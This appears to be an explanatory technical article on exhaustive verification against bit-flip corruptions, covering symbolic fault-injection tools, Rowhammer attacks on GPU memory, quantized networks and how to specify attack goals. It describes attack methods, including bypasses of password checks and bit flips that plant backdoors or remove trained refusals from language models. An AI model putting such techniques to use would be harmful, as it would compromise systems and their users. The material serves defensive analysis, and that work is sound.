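# Exhaustive search for worst-case corruptions of neural network weights and activations

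## How exhaustive corruption search works in programs, and what a neural network stores

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding a large collection of stored numbers. Training sets these numbers, and the computer holds them in memory as strings of 0s and 1s. Radiation or an electrical disturbance can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a bit flip. An attacker can also cause bit flips. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip over and over until charge leaks between cells and changes what the neighbouring rows hold, even though the program has no access to those rows. A single flip can change a number substantially. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example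 of an 8-bit number that goes from 85 to −43 when its leading bit changes.

Exhaustive corruption search identifies harmful corruptions before they happen. A corruption is any change to a stored number that the designer did not intend, whether by accident or by attack. The analyst first fixes a corruption model, which is the set of corruptions that the analysis allows, and an attack goal, which is the behaviour that would count as success for an attacker. The search then either lists every allowed corruption that reaches the goal or establishes that there is none. Trying corruptions at random cannot rule them all out. Researchers first built such tools for ordinary programs, where most of the questions that arise for neural networks came up earlier in a simpler form.

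### One symbol for every wrong value

Testers usually check how a program handles memory errors by fault injection, in which they run the program, overwrite a value partway through, and observe what happens. They try only a sample of the possible corruptions because there are so many. A 32-bit register, one of the small storage cells inside a processor, can hold about 4.3 billion different values, and even a short program offers hundreds of moments at which to overwrite it.

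*SymPLFIED* (Pattabiraman, Nakka and colleagues, 2008) replaced the sampling with a calculation on a single symbol. The tool, which shares the paper's name, runs the program, replaces one value with the symbol err, and continues. The symbol stands for every wrong value at once. Adding an integer to err gives err. Multiplying err by an integer also gives err, unless the integer is 0, in which case the result is 0 and the error disappears. When the program compares err with something, the result could be true or false, so the tool forks the run and follows both cases. If the program uses err as a memory address, it may read any location or stop with an illegal-address exception.

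A loop that computes a factorial shows how this reduces the number of cases to check. Suppose the error corrupts the loop counter. The run forks at the next test of the loop condition. One copy leaves the loop and prints the product so far, and the other runs another iteration and reaches the same test. With n passes through the loop, there are at most n + 1 cases to consider, whereas fault injection would have to try every possible value of the counter to guarantee finding the same outcomes. In general, the number of forks can still double at every test, so the tool also caps the number of instructions in a run.

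Marking every corrupted value as err can cause false alarms. If the program copies a corrupted value from A to B, the two are equal in any real run, but the tool marks both as err and doesn't record that they are equal. It may then report an outcome that could occur only if A and B differed. A solver that tracks the conditions attached to each fork removes some of these false alarms. Pattabiraman and colleagues accept the rest because, they argue, someone designing error checks would rather guard against a few impossible errors than miss a possible one.

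Their main test was tcas, a program of about 140 lines of C that advises pilots how to keep two aircraft vertically apart. They chose an input for which the correct advice is to go up, and searched for errors in a single register that would make the program finish normally with a different answer. They split the job into 150 searches with a limit of 30 minutes each. The tool found one error that turns the upward advisory into a downward one. It occurs in the register that holds a function's return address. If the error changes that address to the location of the code that sets the downward advisory, the function returns there instead.

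For comparison, the researchers injected errors into the same program on a simulator, using three extreme values and three random ones for each register. Neither 6,253 injections nor a longer campaign of 41,082, which took 35 hours, produced the downward advisory. Injection was unlikely to produce it, because the error has to hit one register at one moment with one particular address out of billions. The study is good evidence that the symbolic method finds errors that sampling misses, but 65 of the 150 symbolic searches ran out of time, so it does not establish that tcas has no other error of the same kind.

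### Finding the exact value an attacker needs

Defending against an attacker calls for knowing which wrong value in a given register causes trouble, while for accidents it may be enough to know that some value does. A year after SymPLFIED, the same group built a second tool, SymPLAID, to find these specific values. *Discovering Application-Level Insider Attacks Using Symbolic Execution* (Pattabiraman, Nakka and colleagues, 2009) describes the tool. The assumed attacker is an insider in the program itself, such as a malicious library that runs in the same memory. This insider can overwrite data but not the program's code, and wants to leave as small a trace as possible, so the tool allows only one overwritten value per run.

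The user of SymPLAID supplies the program in assembly language (the low-level instructions that the processor executes), a fixed input, the points where the attacker can act, and the goal as a logical formula. The tool runs the program on that input up to one of the attack points, then replaces the content of a single register or memory location with a symbol. As the run continues, arithmetic on the symbol produces expressions such as "the symbol plus 4", where SymPLFIED would have written err again.

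The tool has to fork the run at two kinds of instruction. If the program uses an expression with the symbol as a memory address, the tool makes one copy of the run for each possible address, and the symbol has a definite value in that copy from then on. If the program branches on such an expression, the tool makes two copies, attaches the branch condition to one and its negation to the other, and drops any copy whose conditions contradict each other. Whenever a surviving copy reaches the goal, the tool prints it. The tool then repeats the procedure for the next value and the next attack point. The output is a list of attacks, each with the point in the program, the item to overwrite and the value to write there.

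Pattabiraman and colleagues illustrate this on a short function that checks a password. The function reads the system's password into a temporary buffer and copies it to a buffer called src. It then reads the user's password into the same temporary buffer and copies that to a buffer called dst. Finally it compares dst with src, up to a length len, and returns 1 if they match. The goal is a return value of 1 when the user has typed the wrong password. The attacker may overwrite an argument just before any of the function calls. SymPLAID found eight kinds of attack, of which these are three:

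| Attack point | Item to overwrite | New value | Why the wrong password passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the comparison | len | 0 or less | The comparison stops at once and reports a match |
| Before the comparison | dst | The address of the src buffer | The function compares the system password with itself |
| Before the user's password goes into dst | dst | An address just ahead of the src buffer | The zero that ends the copied string lands on the first character of src, so src becomes empty; dst was never filled, so it is empty too |

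The first row comes from a branch. Because len is a symbol, the run forks when the comparison tests whether anything is left to compare, and the function returns 1 in the copy where len is 0 or less. The second row comes from a memory access. The tool makes a copy of the run for each possible value of dst, and in one of them dst holds the address of src. Most programmers would think of both attacks if they read the code closely. People tend to miss attacks like the third, which works only if the buffers were initially full of zeros. Pattabiraman and colleagues then used a debugger to corrupt the chosen variables in a running program and confirmed that all the attacks in their list succeed.

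Copying the run for every possible address is feasible only because the tool is searching for a specific goal. The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the program and its memory, but very few of them satisfy the attacker's goal, and the tool can abandon a copy as soon as it is clear that the copy can't reach it. For example, once the comparison in the password function finds a mismatch, the function is bound to return 0, so the tool can abandon that copy. Pattabiraman and colleagues call this pruning the key to the method's scalability. With a vaguer goal, such as finding every corruption that changes the program's behaviour in some way, the tool could abandon almost no copies.

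Even with pruning, the search was slow on real code. The group searched the part of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, that decides whether to let a user in. They first replaced its more complicated functions with simplified ones, which reduced it to about 250 lines of C, or about 500 assembly instructions. The attacker could overwrite any register before any instruction. They split the search into 50 tasks of ten instructions each, with a 48-hour limit per task. The whole search took at most 36 days of computing time, or up to about an hour and three quarters per instruction, though a cluster finished it in under two days.

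OpenSSH keeps a dummy record for unknown usernames, with a flag that marks the record as invalid. The tool found, as the group expected, that an attacker could set this flag. It also found an attack through the stack pointer, the register that marks where a function may keep its temporary data. If the attacker moves this pointer just before the password comparison, the comparison function writes its own data over the caller's temporary data, including the variable that records whether the user is valid. The new value happens to be an address, which is not zero, and the program treats any nonzero value as "valid".

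Such a list may be less reliable than the paper suggests. The paper describes the constraint solving as free of false positives, but in the slides for *Discovering Application-level Insider Attacks using Symbolic Execution*, Pattabiraman, Kalbarczyk and Iyer claim only "few false positives" and show a spurious attack from the OpenSSH study. They also describe a trade-off between the two tools, with SymPLFIED more scalable and SymPLAID more accurate.

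### How far the program tools have come

Later work has mostly tried to avoid the forking. In *Adversarial Reachability for Program-level Security Analysis* (2023), Ducousso, Bardin and Potet put the corruption, which they call a fault, inside the formula that the solver handles. Where the program sets x to some expression, their tool, BINSEC/ASE, sets x to an arbitrary value if a fault occurs there and to the expression otherwise. One formula then covers both the clean run and the corrupted run, so the fault adds no new path. On a small program that checks a four-digit PIN, the forking method explored 166 paths for one fault and 2,994 for two, and beyond four faults it exceeded a limit of 12 hours. The new encoding needed 9 paths and 0.2 seconds for any number of faults from one to ten. The individual formulas are harder to solve, but across the benchmarks the tool handled ten faults, while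 forking began to time out at three. They also analysed the 3,200 lines of C start-up code in WooKey, a secure USB drive. Allowing one fault, they found two known attacks and a third that the previous published analysis had left out.

*Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software Under Fault Attacks* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work in another way. Many paths through a program end with the same stretch of code, so the tool summarizes that stretch once and uses the summary to skip later visits that would find nothing new. The researchers tested 112 programs of up to 733 lines, with at most four faults and only one for the most complex programs. Their method found violations in 90 of the programs, against 76 for the fault model of Ducousso and colleagues. The gain comes from modelling a different fault, in which the processor skips a jump instruction. The method does not cover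 arbitrary data corruption, which is the case that matters for a neural network because the network's behaviour depends almost wholly on its data. After nearly two decades of progress, exhaustive analysis can handle programs of a few hundred lines, or a few thousand with a single fault.

### What a network stores and computes

The simplest neural networks consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results, usually along with another stored number called a bias. Training produces the weights and biases, which stay in memory and are used for every input, so a corrupted weight affects every input until someone reloads the network. An activation is a number that the network computes for one input and holds in memory while processing it, so a corrupted activation is gone by the next input.

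Layers that only multiply and add could be combined into a single layer, so a network needs another kind of operation between them. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is right when the margin is positive, and an attacker who wants a wrong answer has to make the margin negative.

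Networks commonly store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. To save memory, engineers often convert the weights to 4-bit or 8-bit integers, producing a quantized network. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues use, each layer has one scale. For 4-bit weights, the scale is one-seventh of the largest absolute value among the layer's weights and biases. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives an integer from −7 to 7. When the network runs, it multiplies each integer by the scale to recover an approximation of the original weight, then does the rest of the arithmetic in floating point.

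Memory holds these integers in two's complement, the standard way of writing negative numbers in binary. The bits of a 4-bit number count for −8, 4, 2 and 1, from left to right. So 0111 is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, while 1111 is −8 + 7 = −1. The leading bit determines the sign, and flipping it changes the number by 8, more than half of the range. A flip can also produce a value that quantization never would. For example, flipping the leading bit of 0000 gives 1000, which is −8.

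A network small enough to work through by hand, from Zhang and colleagues, has two inputs, two hidden neurons (so called because they lie between the inputs and the outputs) and two outputs. It has no biases, only these eight weights:

| Weight | Integer | Bits | Scale | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1, from input 1 | −7 | 1001 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Hidden neuron 1, from input 2 | −3 | 1101 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
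| Hidden neuron 2, from input 1 | 3 | 0011 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hidden neuron 2, from input 2 | 7 | 0111 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Output 1, from hidden neuron 1 | −7 | 1001 | 1/7 | −1 |
| Output 1, from hidden neuron 2 | 0 | 0000 | 1/7 | 0 |
| Output 2, from hidden neuron 1 | 6 | 0110 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| Output 2, from hidden neuron 2 | −1 | 1111 | 1/7 | −1/7 |

For the input (1, 1), hidden neuron 1 adds −0.7 and −0.3 to get −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Hidden neuron 2 adds 0.3 and 0.7 to get 1, which stays 1. Output 1 is then −1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and output 2 is 6/7 × 0 − 1/7 × 1 = −1/7. The network predicts class 1 with a margin of 1/7.

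Flipping the leading bit of the last weight changes the pattern from 1111 to 0111, the integer from −1 to 7, and the value in use from −1/7 to 1. Output 2 becomes 1, so the network predicts class 2. A bit is critical if flipping it alone achieves the attack goal, as it does here.

### Sound and complete

An analysis method is sound if it never declares a network safe when an allowed corruption reaches the goal. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either safe or unsafe. A sound method can be incomplete, answering "unknown" when its approximations are too coarse to decide. The first stage of Zhang and colleagues' verifier does this, and an exact second stage then takes over. Random testing is not sound if one reads "nothing found" as "safe".

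Both guarantees hold only for the stated corruption model and input region, the set of inputs the claim covers. That region may be a single input, as in SymPLAID. A sound verdict of "safe" against one bit flip on one image does not establish safety against two flips, or against the same flip on another image.

The two literatures use these terms differently, which can mislead someone reading both. Pattabiraman and colleagues call SymPLFIED sound because it misses no error, which fits the definition above. Ducousso and colleagues, who aim to find attacks, call an analysis correct if every attack it reports is real, and complete if it finds every attack there is. Their "complete" therefore means what "sound" means in verification.

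### From programs to networks

A computer stores each of a network's weights as a finite string of bits, although calculations often idealize weights as real numbers. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, a 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion, and the entire memory of the small network above is 32 bits. All possible corruptions of a network could therefore be listed in principle, as they could for the registers of OpenSSH, but the list for a network with billions of weights would be far too long to work through. Neither SymPLFIED nor SymPLAID could be applied directly to a neural network, because both omit floating-point arithmetic. The SymPLAID group considered this a minor limitation because security-critical code seldom uses floating point, but neural networks use it for nearly all their arithmetic.

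ReLUs act as the network's branches. Each one tests whether a number is positive, returning the number if it is and 0 if it isn't, so a corruption can disappear there much as it can in a program. Flipping the leading bit of the first weight in the table changes −7 to 1. Hidden neuron 1 then adds 0.1 and −0.3 to get −0.2, and ReLU returns 0 as before. SymPLFIED's rule that err times 0 is 0 also has a counterpart. Hidden neuron 1 is 0 for the input (1, 1), so the two output weights that multiply it could take any value without affecting the output. For the input (−1, 0), the same neuron is 0.7, and both weights affect the output.

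The resemblance is limited because a corruption can spread further in a network than in the password function, where a corrupted argument has only a few later uses. If every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, one corrupted activation can alter that entire layer and nearly everything after it. Every later ReLU whose input might now be positive or negative adds another fork, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations. The networks on which Zhang and colleagues tested their verifier have as many as 5,120 hidden neurons. The goal also helps less with pruning. In the password function, a copy of the run ends as soon as the function is bound to return 0, but the goal for a network is normally a condition on the output scores, which are not computed until the last layer.

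Merging all wrong values into one symbol avoids the forks but discards too much information. Suppose that the input is still (1, 1) and a corruption in the weights of hidden neuron 2 turns its activation into err. Output 1 is 0 × err, which is 0, and output 2 is −1/7 × err, which is err. Comparing 0 with err could go either way, so the analysis has to report that class 2 may win. But class 2 can at best tie, because ReLU never returns a negative number and output 2 is therefore at most 0, however the weights were corrupted. Tracking just the sign of the corrupted value would be enough to rule out a win for class 2.

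## Choosing which corruptions to allow

The err symbol lets a corrupted number take any value, so an analysis that uses it will sometimes report attacks that cannot happen. Allowing too few corruptions is worse, because a verdict of "safe" then doesn't cover everything that real faults and attackers can do. The corruption model must specify where a corruption can occur, how long it lasts, how many values it changes and what they can change to.

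### Location, duration and number

Rowhammer attackers mostly target weights, because activations rarely stay in memory long enough to attack. A fault model that corrupts activations is better suited to accidents, such as a particle striking the processor during a calculation. Language models are a partial exception, because they keep some activations in a key-value cache while writing a reply. They reuse these activations for every later word, so one corrupted entry can affect the rest of the reply.

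Many networks use one stored weight in several places. An image network may apply the same small grid of weights to every part of the picture, and some language models use a single table both to look up input words and to score candidates for the next word. If the corruption is in main memory, every use gets the wrong value. If it is in a temporary copy made for one part of the calculation, only that part uses the wrong value. The analyst has to specify which case applies. Suppose one weight multiplies 1 in two places and the next layer subtracts one result from the other. Corrupting the stored weight does not affect the result of the subtraction, because both numbers change by the same amount. An analysis that treats the two uses as separate unknowns will report that the difference could be anything. SymPLFIED gave the same kind of false alarm after losing the information that A and B were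 equal.

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter up to m weights or biases and flip up to n bits in each. With m = n = 2, an attacker could change the first weight of the small network from 1001 to 0011 (−7 to 3) and the second from 1101 to 1001 (−3 to −7). For the input (1, 1), hidden neuron 1 then adds 0.3 and −0.7 to get −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0 as before, so these three flips have no effect. Three flips in three different weights would exceed the limit of m = 2.

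Zhang and colleagues allow one altered parameter by default. Flipping a single bit can be enough to plant a backdoor, which makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular pattern and leaves its other answers largely unchanged. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) reports a success rate of up to 99.9% for a one-bit attack of this kind on a full-precision network, and Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, reached the same figure on quantized networks.

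### Four ways to describe the new value

The last weight in the small network is stored as 1111 and used as −1/7. If the input is (1, 1) and the other seven weights are intact, output 1 is 0 and output 2 equals this weight, so class 2 wins whenever the weight rises above 0.

Limiting the number of flipped bits most closely describes Rowhammer and particle strikes on memory cells. One flip can change this weight's integer from −1 to 7, −5, −3 or −2, and only 7 is harmful. Because the set of allowed corruptions is finite, a program can try them all, or a solver can treat each bit as a binary unknown.

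An interval around the old value suits small errors of unknown size, such as rounding, or drift in the weights that some experimental chips store as electrical charge. An interval can also replace a list of flips. The smallest interval that contains −1/7 and its four flipped values runs from −5/7 to 1. An analysis can bound the output for the whole interval at once, and if no value in the interval is harmful, none of the flips is either. But the interval includes values that no single flip can produce, such as 1/2, so a failure to prove safety may be a false alarm. Deciding exactly whether a network with interval weights is safe can also be computationally hard.

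A third option limits the total distance that all the weights move, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This limit fits changes that affect every weight a little, as when someone trains the network further, but flips in a memory chip don't follow it. It also lets the analyst use the gradient (the rate at which the margin changes with each weight) to find the most damaging direction for a small change.

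Distance is a poor substitute for a count of flips. Suppose only the four output weights of the small network can change. The smallest change that brings the margin from 1/7 to 0 lowers the weight from hidden neuron 2 to output 1 by 1/14 and raises the last weight by 1/14, a distance of about 0.10. The harmful bit flip moves the last weight by 8/7, or about 1.14. A distance budget that allows that flip would also allow many smaller changes that no flip can make, so the analysis would classify some networks as unsafe even though no single flip can harm them.

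The last option is to allow any value. This describes an attacker who can write directly to memory, like the malicious library in SymPLAID's threat model, or a memory location that has failed completely. Symbolic analysis works well here because the analyst can leave the weight as an unknown v and get back a condition, in this case v > 0, that covers all the harmful values. Zhang and colleagues exclude attackers with direct memory access from their study.

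### How the number format determines the damage

The leading bit of an 8-bit integer counts for −128, so flipping it turns 85 into −43. Zhang and colleagues set the scale so that 127 steps equal the largest absolute value among the layer's weights and biases. A single flip therefore cannot change a weight by much more than that value.

Floating-point numbers have no such protection. The format stores a sign, an exponent and a fraction called the mantissa. A weight of 0.078125 is 1.25 × 2⁻⁴, and the 32-bit format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, which gives 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the leading bit of the stored exponent gives 11111011, or 251. The exponent is now 251 − 127 = 124, so the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, a 38-digit number.

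| Format | Flipped bit | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.001 | Sign | 0.085 | −0.043 |
| 16-bit float | Top exponent bit | 0.078125 | 5,120 |
| bfloat16 | Top exponent bit | 0.078125 | 1.25 × 2¹²⁴ |
| 32-bit float | Top exponent bit | 0.078125 | 1.25 × 2¹²⁴ |
| 32-bit float | Top mantissa bit | 0.078125 | 0.109375 |

The ordinary 16-bit float has five exponent bits, so the flip multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the flip does as much damage as in the 32-bit format. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or the error code "not a number", so an analysis that uses ordinary real numbers has to treat these cases separately.

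Almost every weight is exposed to this flip, because the top exponent bit is 0 for any number between -2 and 2. *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024) found the bit set to 1 in only 13 of the 221,794 parameters of a small image network.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) compared exponent and mantissa flips on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card running networks with 16-bit floats. They used four memory cells that Rowhammer could flip from 0 to 1. With each cell they made 50 attempts on each of five image networks, flipping a bit in a different weight each time. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit, and with each of these the worst attempt cut ResNet50's accuracy from about 80% to below 0.1%. The other two lined up with mantissa bits, and flipping them never lowered a network's accuracy by as much as a tenth of a percentage point. None of the flips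 they found lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit float.

Quantized networks also contain numbers in wider formats, which are easy to overlook when defining a corruption model. Abumandour found that software for 8-bit networks commonly uses 32-bit numbers for biases and for the constants that rescale a layer's values. These numbers made up 0.5% of the stored data in DenseNet121, an image network, but a median of 14 random bit flips among them reduced its accuracy from 84% to chance.

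The scale is another such number. In the small network, flipping the sign bit of the output layer's scale turns 1/7 into −1/7. For the input (1, 1), output 2 then goes from −1/7 to 1/7 and class 2 wins, although all eight stored integers are unchanged. In *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in quantized vision transformers, a type of image network, by attacking their scales. With 50 flipped bits, they had a success rate above 90% on every network they tried, and they needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier method. Zhang and colleagues' budget covers weights and biases but not scales, so their verdict of "safe" does not rule out this attack.

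### What faults and attackers have done to real memory

Bits in ordinary computer memory have become easier to flip over time. Abumandour reports that the number of accesses needed to cause a first flip fell from 139,000 in older DDR3 chips to 4,800 in newer low-power DDR4 chips. Graphics cards, on which most large networks run, looked much safer until recently. GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, produced eight flips across four banks (sections of a memory chip) after about 30 hours on each bank. It produced none on two other Nvidia models, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

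Several stronger attacks followed in 2026. GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, while newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory held out. In September, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, presented a far more powerful attack on GDDR6. They compared it with earlier attacks on graphics cards and with Blacksmith, a leading attack on ordinary memory:

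| Attack | Memory | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 graphics card | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 graphics card | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 graphics card | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 graphics card | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 graphics card | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 graphics card | 377,552 |
| Blacksmith | Ordinary DDR4 memory | Up to 550,000 |

These figures weaken one argument for small budgets. Zhang and colleagues allow only one altered parameter, partly because common attack tools typically achieve only one flip, and *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* likewise calls several simultaneous flips highly difficult in practice. GPUThor caused about one flip per second on the A5000. But those flips were spread across the card, and the GPUThor experiments did not test whether an attacker could cause several flips in chosen weights.

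An attacker cannot flip any bit they choose, because differences between individual memory cells determine which bits can flip and in which direction. Of the eight flips in GPUHammer, six turned a 0 into a 1 and two did the reverse. Attackers gain some choice by influencing which data the computer places on a weak cell. Lin and colleagues could put different weights there, but the flip always hit the same bit position within the weight. Even at the GPUThor rate for the A5000, only about one bit in 23,000 is flippable, so an attacker probably can't flip a bit chosen in advance unless they can move the data. An analyst who cannot predict where the weights will sit in memory should still treat every bit as exposed.

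Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim much finer control, reporting that they flipped one to three chosen bits of a language model in ordinary memory with a success rate of 96% to 98%. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that only certain cells can flip. Their results also list 61,684 flips for a single target bit, which looks more like a count of attempts than of confirmed changes. Less contentiously, they found that the model stopped working entirely after flips in its file's header or metadata, which a budget covering only weights would leave out.

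Error-correcting memory removes most single bit flips. It stores extra bits with each block of data, which let it repair one flip in a block and detect two. Nvidia recommends it as a defence, but some cloud providers leave it off because it slows the card and takes up memory. With correction off, GPUThor caused about 189,000 flips on four cards. In 387 cases a 16-byte block contained two flips, and in two cases it contained three.

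Lin and colleagues then ran GPUThor on the A6000 with error correction on. They recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that it treated as a single flip and "repaired" by changing a fourth bit. A detected error shuts down the programs on the card, but they could keep using the bad data for about 10 milliseconds. The failed repairs often changed further bits, leaving between 2 and 13 wrong bits within 32 bytes. A better budget for this kind of memory would therefore allow several flips close together, within a block that holds 32 eight-bit weights, instead of one flip anywhere.

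Accidental bit flips can land anywhere, so the proportion of harmful bits is more informative than whether one exists. Abumandour flipped random bits throughout several 8-bit networks, and most took no serious damage from 50 accumulated flips. The smallest began to fail at around 40. With 32-bit floats, the proportion of parameters in which a single flip could halve the accuracy ranged from 0.24% to 51% across networks.

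### Why the budget has to be limited

If an attacker can change everything, there is no need to search, because the attacker can replace the weights with those of another network that behaves as the attacker likes. This is possible for every network, so finding such an attack gives no information about the one under study. The same is true if the attacker can change the final scores, because the attacker can then give any class the highest score.

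Limiting the number of changes is not enough if each change can be any size. Most networks add a bias to each final score, and raising one bias far enough makes its class win for every input in the region. A search that lets any one parameter take any value will find this attack in every such network. The analyst can avoid this result by limiting the new values to those a few bit flips can produce, or by excluding the last layer if an integrity check or something similar protects it. Elsewhere in a network, a search over unrestricted values can still be informative. In the small network, for example, no change to the weights into hidden neuron 2 can make class 2 win for the input (1, 1).

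When an attacker's capabilities are unknown, the analyst can start by allowing one flip and raise the limit until a harmful corruption appears. The analyst can then compare networks by the smallest number of flips that causes harm.

Some attackers gain nearly unlimited access. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. This let them read and write all of the A6000's memory. They then changed one branch instruction in a library that networks use for arithmetic, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0 although no weight had changed. With the stronger GPUThor flips and error correction off, taking over a card took about a minute on each of four GPU models. A limit on flipped weight bits does not cover this kind of attack, even though it starts with a bit flip. A "safe" verdict under that limit therefore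 holds only if the attacker cannot reach the page tables or the program code.

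## Choosing an attack goal that can be checked

A search has to check whether the attack has succeeded on each corrupted network. *One bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) sorts the goals of bit-flip attacks into three kinds: cutting accuracy to the level of random guessing, planting a hidden trigger, and changing the output for particular inputs. Only the third can be checked directly with a single search.

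### A condition on inputs and a condition on outputs

Zhang and colleagues state what a network must do as a pair of conditions. The first, φ, says which inputs count. The second, ψ, says what the output must look like for those inputs. If ρ stands for a corruption and N^ρ for the network after it, the network tolerates the corruption model when

for every allowed ρ and every input x: if φ(x) holds, then ψ(N^ρ(x)) holds.

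The attack goal is a violation of this pair, which means one allowed corruption and one input such that φ holds and ψ fails.

For the small network, let φ be "both input numbers lie between 0.5 and 1" and ψ be "class 1 has the highest score". Without corruption, hidden neuron 1 is always 0 in this region and hidden neuron 2 is at least 0.5, so the margin is at least 1/14 and the pair holds. Flipping the leading bit of the last weight makes output 2 equal to hidden neuron 2, so class 2 wins and the pair fails.

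If the corruption model allows no flips, the same definition reduces to whether the original network is right on every input in the region. This is worth checking first, because if the network already gets one of those inputs wrong, every corruption that doesn't change that answer will look like a successful attack.

How the output condition treats ties can change whether a corruption counts as an attack. For example, flipping the leading bits of both weights into hidden neuron 2 turns 3 into −5 and 7 into −1. For the input (1, 1), the neuron then adds −0.5 and −0.1, ReLU returns 0, and both class scores are 0. Software commonly picks the first of the tied classes, which happens to be the correct one here, but an analysis that requires a strictly positive margin for the correct class will report an attack.

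The other is the error code "not a number". In standard floating-point arithmetic, every greater-than or less-than comparison with this code is false. A program that checks whether a rival's score is greater than the correct one will therefore record a broken network as safe. The program should instead check whether the correct score is greater than every rival's and count anything else as a failure.

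### Seven goals in order of difficulty

| Goal | Can it be a formula? | Inputs it can cover | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input misclassified | Yes | One input, or any input in a region | Comparing scores |
| A chosen wrong answer | Yes | One input, or any input in a region | Comparing scores |
| Output is not a number or leaves a safe range | Yes, if the analysis models overflow | One input, or any input in a region | Comparing outputs with fixed limits |
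| Accuracy lost over a test set | Yes, as a count of wrong answers | The listed test inputs | The test set's labels and a threshold |
| One prompt answered wrongly, others still right | Yes, for listed prompts and a fixed way of choosing words | The listed prompts | A keyword for the target, reference answers for the others |
| Hidden trigger | Yes, for a list; over a region it mixes "some" and "all" | Listed inputs with and without the trigger | Thresholds for success and for lost accuracy |
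| Loss of trained refusals | No | A sample of prompts | A person or another model acting as judge |

Making the network output a specific wrong class is a stricter goal than causing a misclassification of any kind, so fewer corruptions achieve it. With ten classes, an analyst can search separately for corruptions that produce each of the nine wrong classes, then combine the results to cover all misclassifications.

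Language models fit the same scheme at the level of single tokens, the words or word fragments that make up a reply. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for the first president of the United States. For the first token of the name, "George" scored 26.4 and "John" 17.4. When they replaced "George" with "John", the model continued with "Adams". A corruption that closes this gap of 9 therefore produces a particular false answer. If the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the goal of getting a given sentence in reply to a given prompt can be written as a series of score comparisons, one for each token in the sentence.

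A safe range suits networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle, instead of a class. This goal is also easy to test because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. With floating-point weights, an attacker may push values out of range by accident. When Guo and colleagues ran an older search method on three language models with bfloat16 weights, the first flip it chose in each model pushed values out of range and stopped the program with an error. They then restricted the search to flips that keep each weight within the range already present in its layer. An analyst who copies that restriction will miss corruptions that crash the system, so it belongs in the corruption model only if crashes do not matter.

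### "Some" and "all"

Zhang and colleagues look for a corruption that makes the network fail on at least one input. A solver can treat the corrupted bits and the input as unknowns in one problem and search for both together. Zhang and colleagues classify this problem as NP-complete, which means that a proposed corruption and input can be checked quickly, with one run of the network, but no known method finds such a pair quickly in every case.

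An accuracy collapse requires a corruption that makes the network fail on all inputs, or nearly all. A single run can't confirm that a proposed corruption does this. The analysis has to show that the network fails on every input in the region, which is a separate verification problem, and it may have to repeat this for one corruption after another.

Two flips in the small network show the difference. The network assigns (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to class 1. Flipping the leading bit of the second weight changes it from −3 to 5. For (0, 1), hidden neuron 1 becomes 0.5, the scores become −0.5 and about 0.33, and class 2 wins. For the other two inputs, hidden neuron 1 is still 0 and class 1 still wins. Flipping the leading bit of the last weight is far worse, because output 1 can then never rise above 0 and output 2 can never fall below 0, so class 2 wins for every input that activates either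 hidden neuron. Both flips are valid counterexamples for (0, 1), and a tool that stops at the first counterexample may return either one.

The same ambiguity affects larger tests. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test images correctly, and a verifier, taking the images one at a time, finds a harmful corruption for 100 of them and proves the other 900 safe. Accuracy can fall to 90% if a single corruption makes the network misclassify all 100, but it never falls below 99.9% if no corruption affects more than one image. The 900 proofs guarantee that accuracy stays at 90% or more under any allowed corruption, but counterexamples found separately for each image don't show that it can fall that far.

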